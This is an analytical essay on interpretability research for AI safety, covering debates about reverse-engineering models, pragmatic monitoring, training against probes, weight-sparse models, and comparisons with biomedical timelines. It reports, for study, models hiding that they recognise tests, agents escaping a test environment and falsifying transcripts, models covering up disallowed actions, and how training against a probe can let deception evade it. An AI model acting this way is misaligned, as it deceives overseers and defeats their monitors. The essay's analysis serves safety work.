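Krueger (2022) argues in *Cars and Elephants* that even if the sceptics are wrong and people can understand powerful AI systems completely, reverse-engineering is probably not the best way to make them safe. If such systems can work on principles simple enough for people to grasp, developers could build those principles in from the start. He imagines someone who wants a safe car and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. It makes more sense to repair the car than to study the elephant in the hope of making it safe and predictable.

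The car stands for an approach that Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which developers build AI from separate modules and use formal methods to check them. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger says the main obstacle to either approach is people's limited ability to understand the explanation, and he sees no reason reverse-engineering would make this easier. Koen Holtman, commenting on the original post, drew a parallel with software, where engineers who need provably safe programs long ago stopped trying to prove that a tangled program is safe after it has passed its tests.

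The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that nobody has a car to repair. In his view, AI researchers study the elephant because they don't yet know the principles they would need to build an engine. Neel Nanda argued that even if people could identify a model's pieces and see how they fit together, they might still be unable to design the pieces and connections themselves.

The *lac* operon supports Nanda, since engineers still rely on screening to get new versions of a switch that biologists described in 1961. Krueger's argument holds only if people who can fully describe a system can also design one, which has often not been true in biology. But this reply is also a problem for people who hope to design safe AI through interpretability, because even a full description of a model might not be enough to design a safe one.

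Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, broadly agreed with Krueger about complete reverse-engineering, but thought that interpretability could be useful with far less. He argued that researchers could get some evidence of whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger called this "almost trivially true" but said they probably disagreed about how much evidence it would give. He thought researchers would probably have to understand how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to determine whether it was lying.

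If a detector finds signs of deception and further experiments confirm them, the developer has learned something important, even without understanding most of the model. Krueger accepts this, and says interpretability could be useful as an extra "danger detector" that misses a lot. Drawing conclusions is much harder when the detector finds nothing. Another commenter, Scott Emmons, asked how anyone could guarantee limits on a model's behaviour without understanding all of its thinking, since the part they didn't understand might break the guarantee. Greenblatt's point is a good reason to build detectors, but it doesn't answer Emmons's question.

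### Does complexity rule out engineering?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to people who think interpretability is impossible by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built. They should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those.

This is only partly convincing, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced. An AI product also often isn't closed, even if the network it is built on is. Krueger notes that an advanced system will probably use resources outside itself, as people do when they write notes to help them remember. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that several AI agents working together may behave like a flock of birds or a market, which is hard to understand by analysing its members one at a time. Reading every weight in each agent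 does not remove that difficulty.

Potts has a better answer to the charge that interpretability has produced almost nothing. In two cases, people improved a complex system by understanding a little more about it. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. Researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found better ways to represent it, which helped later models handle much longer texts.

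Potts concedes that safety has no comparable success. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

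Complexity alone doesn't make engineering impossible, since people designed the 6502. Its transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, but its designers did not need to study every pair. They grouped transistors into logic gates and gates into larger units such as adders, and each unit responded to its inputs in a known way. Training doesn't require a network to divide so cleanly into units.

Conventional weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This explanation is mechanistic, though its parts are much larger than molecules, so the weather doesn't show that mechanistic explanation is hopeless. Explaining every neuron and adding up the results may never work, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, but AI models might still have larger parts whose interactions are simple enough to follow. If researchers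 found such parts, explanations based on them should keep working when the format of a task changes, which the Chinchilla explanation did only in part.

How exact an explanation has to be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation might be enough to monitor or steer a model, but that guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a much more precise one.

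## The case for using partial understanding now

If a rough explanation is good enough for some purposes, developers can start using interpretability before anyone understands a whole model. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. About a year apart, they announced that they were turning to using partial knowledge of trained models to help with safety. Goodfire and OpenAI have tried to influence what a model learns during training.

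### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now looks for problems that developers must solve for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well, and chooses those where interpretability researchers have an advantage.

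They mainly argue that the field's practical successes have come from highly incomplete understanding. They point to an audit in which Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity from a model to make it less likely to classify its situation as a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been basically useless for this. He added that models a year earlier had not been capable enough for researchers to study such behaviour.

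Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, writes that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and money, and they don't want all of it to stop.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders also mattered. In the first half of 2024, the researchers tried to make autoencoders more accurate without using more features. They succeeded, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful, and Nanda says he learned little in those months.

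They learned more once they compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. One such tool is a linear *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activity. If $h$ is the activity of one layer, the probe estimates the probability that some concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ come from labelled examples. The team predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering did better than sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

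The team now ties its projects to *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests that researchers can run today and that track the goal they care about. For example, researchers who want to stop future models from recognising tests might try to suppress that recognition in a current model. Nanda and colleagues would keep a proxy task only if success on it would make them more confident of reaching the goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

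A proxy task can still mislead, just as a drug can improve a patient's cholesterol without preventing a heart attack. The audit that Nanda and colleagues admire was needed because Anthropic's tests, themselves a proxy, had failed. They had found no misbehaviour, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests.

yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a different objection. Researchers who look inside a model bear extra costs and then have to beat cheaper methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

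This seems too strict, because the comparison with probes was a contest on a metric and also taught researchers what sparse autoencoders are good for. But yogesh is right that understanding does well in such a contest only if it quickly becomes useful.

### Anthropic's monitors

A year later, Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers who traced the Dallas circuit, explained the Anthropic team's own change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

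One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Most monitoring is *black-box*, meaning that a person or another AI model reads the model's outputs and written reasoning. This kind of monitoring will catch less if a model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

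Written records can also be false. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how, in July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Black-box monitoring was still useful, since OpenAI says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

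Another of Lindsey's reasons is the growing need to investigate models' misbehavior. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers did not allow. After such incidents, people want to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the situation led to the behavior, and interpretability is well suited to answering these questions.

According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has proved more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. The method uses two copies of the model. The first turns a piece of the model's activity into a plain-language description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description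 alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. yogesh objects that the first copy can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. They also tested AI agents on a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. This is a proxy task too, because a flaw deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than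 one that arose by accident.

Anthropic now monitors models in public use with systems based on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 therefore looks unlikely to be met.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth having. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 20% of dangerous actions and an internal monitor misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10% of dangerous actions get past both. If the internal monitor catches only actions that the text monitor also catches, 20% still get past. Nanda, whom Henry quotes, thinks that interpretability adds value as long as it has some signal and its errors differ from those of the other defences. A safety case that relies on the 10% figure would need evidence of how much the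 two monitors' mistakes overlap, and developers can measure that overlap only on dangerous actions they know about.

### Whether short horizons starve basic science

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans likely to work within ten years would have made it even harder. The commenter feared that safety researchers were settling for small improvements and that some no longer aspired to solve the whole problem. Others replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress, and that enough of them could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

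The history of the *lac* operon supports the critic. Monod was studying how bacteria grow, and a requirement that his work produce something useful within 18 months would probably have excluded what later became a basic tool of biotechnology. But a method that takes decades to become useful would not help with models that companies are releasing now.

Both teams have kept some room for curiosity-driven research. Nanda's researchers may explore freely in a setting that looks promising, such as training transcripts from Google's Gemini 3. After about two weeks, they look for an objective task that could show whether their findings are true and useful. If there isn't one, they change their approach or move on. Lindsey still lists the basic science of how models think and generalise among his team's priorities.

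Two weeks is very short for some kinds of research. Cammarata spent many months on neurons and circuits before he challenged superposition, and it is hard to think of a safety task that would have justified that work after two weeks. If all the leading laboratories adopted short horizons, this kind of research would be left to outsiders, who could do it only on models whose weights they can get.

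### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns during training, whereas a monitor leaves the model unchanged. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards and train again, hoping the tests catch everything they care about. In *intentional design*, they would look at what the model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. Goodfire compares this change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

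Its example is a piece of text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but it also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $i$, it calculates

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $f_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the model's activity. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the training error would change if the activity at that token changed slightly. Features with a large $a_i$ are the ones that the example would affect most. Some of them have labels to do with pirates, so a developer who wants only the maths knows which to leave out.

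If developers delete the pirate directions from each update, the model eventually learns another way to represent pirate talk, because training still rewards it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the model learns from the data. It admits that pirate talk is a toy problem that developers could solve in other ways, and that its techniques so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. The features may also change meaning as the model learns, so their labels can go out of date during training.

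The most detailed test concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google whose long answers contained about 63 factual claims each. Because checking every claim is expensive, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample using web search. They then trained probes on Gemma's activity to predict the verdicts.

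One probe finds the claims, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When that probability is high, Gemma must keep, retract or correct the claim in a separate exchange. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over the first 300 training steps, scoring with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

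The complete system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from Gemma making fewer mistakes after a correction appeared in the text. With the same monitoring and corrections but no new training, the original model hallucinated around 30% less. Much of the improvement therefore came from a monitor that has to keep running while the model is in use, and that monitor caught only about 56% of the false claims.

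Gemma made about as many claims after the training as before, so it had not become more evasive, and its scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed. One weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so any mistakes it makes consistently could make the method look better than it is. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

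### Training against an internal signal

Many safety researchers worry that training against a probe will teach a model to hide from it. Suppose developers train a model to get a low score from a probe for deception. Training might remove the deception, but it might also just shift the model's activity from $h$ to

$$h' = h - \frac{c}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - c.$$

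The probe's reading falls by $c$, and everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. The parts of the network that carry out the deception can still use those other directions, so the probe stops working while the behaviour continues.

This has happened in experiments that Henry cites, in which Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over training, but a developer who trains against a probe creates those conditions. Goodfire agrees that the simple version of the method fails in this way.

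Prasad and colleagues avoided the problem by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the text the trained model writes, so a change in the trained model's activity earns no reward unless the text changes too. They also rewarded responses for being clear and on topic, which made it harder to exploit the copy with strange wording. The probes still worked after training, even on the trained model's activity. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case correcting mistakes was easier to learn than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this.

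The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to deception. The frozen copy's activity shows how the copy interprets a text, which is useful for judging facts because that activity often gives some indication of whether a claim is true. But the copy may not share an aim that the other model acquired during training. Researchers could also look up Gemma's claims to see whether it had really improved, but there is no equally simple way to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has only learned to write texts that get a low score.

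Training on internal signals could also spoil them as evidence. A clean result from the scan that Amodei wants would mean little if developers had already trained the model against the signals the scan measures. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a thorough test before release could use slower tools that need more. Goodfire admits that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that one tool could no longer interpret might also defeat the others. It calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical for now. Developers would at least need to state in a safety case which internal signals they used in training, so that readers could discount any test that relies on the same ones.

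### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train a model whose mechanisms are simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. This approach is the closest anyone has come to Krueger's suggestion of building on principles that people can understand, although training still determines the mechanisms.

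They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and for each one removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

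Another circuit helps the model decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Because this average shrinks as a list gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had therefore used a description of a mechanism to predict behavior on new inputs correctly, even in models they had not taken apart.

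Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones with the same number of nonzero weights, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

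Even these models are hard to follow on the harder tasks. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing which task to look for. More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

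Gao and colleagues also think sparse models can be useful without competing with ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had opened a piece of text. When they carried this change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

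One proposal is to build a sparse counterpart for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and use it in a safety case. This would take far less compute than building a sparse version of the whole model. The safety case would depend on the bridges between the sparse model and the ordinary one as well as on the explanation of the sparse model, because that explanation could be entirely correct and still leave out something the ordinary model does.

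## How long biology took to get from a known mechanism to a working treatment

Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months. Medicine has rarely moved that fast from a known mechanism to a treatment. The records for sickle cell disease, cystic fibrosis, one form of leukaemia and HIV are good enough to show how long the wait was and what people knew at each step.

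### Sickle cell disease

In sickle cell disease, red blood cells bend into crescents that block small blood vessels, causing severe pain and organ damage. In 1945, the chemist Linus Pauling heard that oxygen prevents the cells from sickling. Eaton (2019), in *Hemoglobin S polymerization and sickle cell disease*, recounts that Pauling immediately guessed that patients had an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and that its molecules joined into long rods when they lost their oxygen.

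Pauling and his colleague Harvey Itano took four years to find evidence. In 1949 they showed that normal and sickle haemoglobin carry different electric charges, though they could detect no difference in size or shape. Pauling suspected a difference in a few charged amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. He was right, but he effectively withdrew the idea a year later because chemists could not find the difference. In 1957, Vernon Ingram found that the difference was a single amino acid.

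Biologists now knew the exact fault, but not how the faulty molecules stick together. The first published structure of the rods probably came from a bacterial contaminant, and the correct one followed only in the late 1970s. Researchers also discovered that the rods form after a delay $t$, which depends very steeply on the concentration $c$ of haemoglobin in the cell:

$$t \propto c^{-30}.$$

A 10% drop in concentration should therefore make the delay about 24 times as long ($0.9^{-30}$). Most cells escape the narrowest vessels before rods form, so a drug would only have to lengthen the delay enough for more to escape. *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* (Blundell, 2017) describes compounds that chemists had designed by 1984, from the structure of haemoglobin, to prevent sickling. At the end of 2019, Eaton was still calling for an inexpensive anti-sickling pill.

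Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment that arrived in 2023, instead raises levels of fetal haemoglobin, a form that the body mostly stops making after birth. In 1948, a year before Pauling's paper, Janet Watson had suggested that newborns with the disease have no symptoms because they still have fetal haemoglobin. Doctors later found that people who inherit both the disease and a tendency to keep making fetal haemoglobin are largely healthy, but nobody knew what turned its production off. *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease* dates the breakthrough to late 2007 and 2008, when two studies searched the whole genome for DNA differences associated with high levels of fetal haemoglobin. They found some of these in BCL11A, a gene that biologists had studied for its role in immune cells and the brain.

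Because BCL11A has these other functions, disabling it everywhere would be dangerous. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* (Tardif, Saby and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then found a stretch of DNA that boosts the gene only in developing red blood cells. Casgevy uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut this stretch in a patient's own blood stem cells. The cells repair the cut imprecisely, which disables the booster, and the red blood cells they produce make fetal haemoglobin again. The treatment leaves the mutation that Ingram traced in place. To correct it, the stem cells would have to copy a template accurately, which they do less efficiently than imprecise repair, so disabling the booster was easier.

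When the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved Casgevy in December 2023, doctors had followed 31 patients for long enough to assess the results. Of these, 29 had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Patients first need high-dose chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells.

### Cystic fibrosis and the trouble with gene therapy

In cystic fibrosis, thick mucus builds up in the lungs and other organs. In 1989, researchers found the gene responsible, CFTR, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets chloride out of cells. They also found the most common mutation, and by 1990 they had corrected the defect in cells in the laboratory by adding a working copy of the gene. Many expected gene therapy to produce a treatment within a few years. The first patient received a dose in 1993.

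*Cystic Fibrosis Gene Therapy in the UK and Elsewhere* (Griesenbach, Pytel and Alton, 2015) reports that gene therapy for cystic fibrosis had been tested in 26 trials with about 450 patients by 2015. Most were too small and short to measure any benefit. *Combining Gene Therapy with Current Modulator Treatments for Cystic Fibrosis* (Buin, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no approved gene therapy for the disease. Patients would probably benefit from about 10% of normal CFTR function, but no trial has reached that level. The particles that carry the gene get trapped in the mucus that the treatment is meant to clear. The cells lining the airways also die, and the new gene is lost with them. If doctors use the same virus to deliver the gene more than once, the immune system may attack it.

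Gene therapy for other diseases had worse problems. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after his immune system reacted violently to a virus carrying the gene for a liver enzyme. That same year, doctors in Paris began using another kind of virus to treat boys born without a working immune system, and doctors in London soon followed. The treatment worked for most of them, but four boys in Paris and one in London later developed leukaemia, and one of the five died. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that promotes cell growth and switched it on. In both diseases, doctors knew which gene was faulty, but they could not predict from this how the body would react to the virus or where the new gene would be inserted.

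Later viruses are safer, but not entirely safe. Tardif and colleagues describe blood cancers in patients treated for a rare brain disease with a newer type of virus. Lyfgenia, a sickle cell therapy approved on the same day as Casgevy, adds a modified haemoglobin gene. It carries the FDA's most serious kind of warning because some patients developed blood cancer. Chemotherapy may have caused some of the cancers in sickle cell patients.

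In the late 1990s, with gene therapy stalled, the American Cystic Fibrosis Foundation decided to pay for a search for ordinary drugs. It telephoned seven companies, and two called back. One of them, Aurora Biosciences, later became part of Vertex. *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis* reports that researchers found ivacaftor by testing nearly 230,000 compounds. The drug, available to patients from 2012, helps a faulty channel to open, but at first it worked only for mutations that a few per cent of patients have. In the most common mutation, very little of the protein reaches the cell surface, so there are few channels to open. In 2019 a triple therapy followed, which adds two drugs that help the protein get there. Tümmler, Pallenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Progress of personalized medicine of cystic fibrosis*, estimate that it suits more than 80% of patients.

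Ivacaftor, the first drug to act on the channel that is faulty in cystic fibrosis, reached patients in 2012, five years before researchers had a detailed structure of the human channel. They found the drug by testing compounds on cells that carried the channel's gene.

### Chronic myeloid leukaemia and HIV

The history of chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, shows how long it can take to prove that something causes a disease. In 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that patients' cancer cells had an unusually short chromosome, later named the Philadelphia chromosome. In 1973, Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces. In the 1980s, researchers found that the swap joins two genes into one, BCR-ABL, and that the resulting protein is a permanently active kinase, an enzyme that passes on signals by attaching phosphate to other proteins.

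*From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that even then, many researchers thought BCR-ABL might accompany the disease without causing it. In 1990, separate laboratories showed that the joined gene alone could cause leukaemia in mice.

Many also doubted that a drug could block one kinase without affecting the others. Humans have 90 kinases of this type, and all of them use the same fuel. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy started with a compound found by screening thousands for activity against a different kinase. They made and tested hundreds of variants and arrived at imatinib, which entered its first trial in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams. American regulators approved the drug in May 2001, after a review of less than three months. In imatinib's largest early trial, 83% of patients survived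 ten years, compared with 10–20% before drugs of this kind.

HIV had the shortest gap between a known mechanism and a working treatment. The virus makes its proteins in long chains, and an enzyme called a protease cuts them into working pieces. Three groups published the protease's structure in 1989. Researchers first described saquinavir, a drug that blocks the enzyme, in 1990 (Weber, Wang and Harrison, 2021, *HIV Protease*), and it won approval in 1995.

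Much of the work had come earlier, however. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Blundell and several other researchers studied renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. They worked out how such enzymes cut proteins, and drug companies used this knowledge to design molecules that block them. In 1978, before AIDS was known, Blundell and others proposed that the enzyme family had evolved from an ancestor with two identical halves. HIV's protease turned out to have this structure, and drugs similar to the renin blockers worked on it. Saquinavir was still a poor medicine by itself, because less than 4% of a dose reached the bloodstream and the virus evolved resistance to it.

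### What the dates add up to

The wait depends heavily on when a mechanism counts as known. The table gives an early date for each disease and, for two of them, a later date by which researchers knew much more.

| Disease | Early starting date | Later starting date | Treatment | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 1949, abnormal haemoglobin | 1957, amino-acid change | 2023, Casgevy | 74 or 66 |
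| Cystic fibrosis | 1989, CFTR gene | same | 2012, ivacaftor | 23 |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | 1960, Philadelphia chromosome | 1990, proof of cause in mice | 2001, imatinib | 41 or 11 |
| HIV | 1989, protease structure | same | 1995, saquinavir | 6 |
| Median | | | | 32 or 17 |

The later dates seem fairer. In 1960, researchers knew only that patients' cancer cells shared the Philadelphia chromosome, which is much like knowing that a feature is active whenever a model lies. The mouse experiments were closer to switching the feature on and seeing the model lie. For a developer who wants to know how long a design takes once the mechanism is established, this second kind of evidence is the better starting point, and counting from it gives a median of 17 years.

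Other reasonable start and end dates change the medians little. Hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug, also raises fetal haemoglobin, though less powerfully than Casgevy, and received American approval for sickle cell disease in 1998. Using that date instead of Casgevy's shortens the sickle cell gap by 25 years but changes neither median. Ending the cystic fibrosis gap at the triple therapy, which helps most patients, adds three and a half years to both medians. Starting the HIV gap in 1978, with the work on related enzymes, leaves the first median at 32 years and raises the second from 17 to 20.

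This stability is partly an illusion, because with four cases the median is the average of the middle two. Four other diseases might give quite different numbers. The range from 6 to 74 years is probably more informative than either median.

### The treatments that never arrived

All four cases are famous because they led to a treatment, so they make the wait look shorter than it usually is. A mechanism that has not led to a treatment has no date to enter in the last column.

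Gene therapy for cystic fibrosis started from the same discovery as ivacaftor and is still unfinished after 37 years. Researchers identified the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease, in 1993, and 30 years later doctors had no approved drug that slowed it. Adding the cystic fibrosis case to the later set of dates gives gaps of 6, 11, 23, at least 37 and 66 years, with a median of 23. Adding Huntington's as well raises the median to at least 26.5 years. If more than half of all known mechanisms never lead to a treatment, the median wait has no finite value.

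Nobody seems to have a good count of those mechanisms, but there are better figures for drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts the failure rate of drugs that enter human trials at about 90%. Companies can try several drugs on each mechanism, so this doesn't mean that 90% of mechanisms are useless. If ten drugs each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. But drugs that rely on the same mistaken idea tend to fail together, so the real chance is probably lower.

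There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who write about slow progress like to cite sickle cell disease for its long delay. Some of that delay had little to do with biology. Tardif and colleagues note that research on the disease has received less money than research on diseases that mainly affect people of European descent. HIV, by contrast, drew intense efforts from many fields at once. The shortest and longest gaps in the table may therefore differ partly because of how many people worked on each problem. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people worked full time on interpretability, which suggests that more effort could shorten the wait there too.

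### What caused the delay, and how much of it software shares

Testing in people accounts for at most about a sixth of the delay. Imatinib took about three years from its first trial to approval, and Casgevy took about four from its first sickle cell patient in 2019. Saquinavir took five years from its first description, and ivacaftor took about six from its discovery, according to *Cystic Fibrosis Bone Disease*. The last two figures include laboratory work, so they overstate trial time. Even so, the four add up to only 18 years of a total wait of 144 years from the early dates, or 106 from the later ones.

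Clinical trials take a minimum amount of time, even when the biology is well understood. Amodei has suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has such a good rat model that about 84% of drugs for it succeed in the final stage of trials, compared with about 58% across all diseases. These trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone.

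Software avoids most of this wait. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and none of them needs months to develop side effects. Rare failures still require a lot of tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate $p$ is below the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

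Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, which is a lot for a hospital but not for a large AI company. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and running more copies of the model does not ensure either.

Most of the remaining delay came from missing knowledge and missing tools, which are hard to separate because biologists were waiting for both at once. In sickle cell disease, they did not identify the target, BCL11A, until 2008, and they had no convenient way to edit it until researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012. Discovering BCL11A's role in 1957 would still have left patients waiting decades for a way to edit it. Biologists with CRISPR that early would not have known where to cut, though they could have used it to search. In leukaemia, missing knowledge was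 the larger problem. Biologists took 30 years to get from finding the abnormal chromosome to proving that it caused the disease, and then eight more to reach the first trial.

Developers of AI models already have the editing tool. They can set any weight to any value without needing a virus to deliver the change or risking an immune reaction. They usually lack an equivalent of BCL11A, a place where a small change has the effect they want and little else. Interpretability researchers can look for such places far faster than geneticists could, for the reasons Goodfire gives about access. This is a strong reason to expect the gap for AI to be shorter than 17 years, perhaps much shorter.

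Changing a model's weights can cause side effects, as gene therapy did when it led to the leukaemias in Paris and London. The virus supplied a missing gene but also switched on a neighbouring one. Similarly, a change to weights that several behaviours share can fix one behaviour and disturb another. Doctors could not undo the treatment in those boys, but a developer who notices a side effect can restore the old weights, so the danger is a side effect that nobody notices before release.

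AI companies also replace their models within months, a problem most of medicine does not have. If researchers had to start again with each model, even a two-year gap between mechanism and treatment would be too long. The sickle cell mutation, by contrast, was the same in 2023 as in 1949, so what Pauling and Ingram learned was still true when Casgevy was approved. HIV is the encouraging precedent, because most of what researchers knew about renin also applied to HIV protease, an enzyme they had never seen. Whether a repair to one model helps with the next depends largely on whether similar features and circuits recur across models, as Olah and colleagues speculated they do.

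### Complete maps

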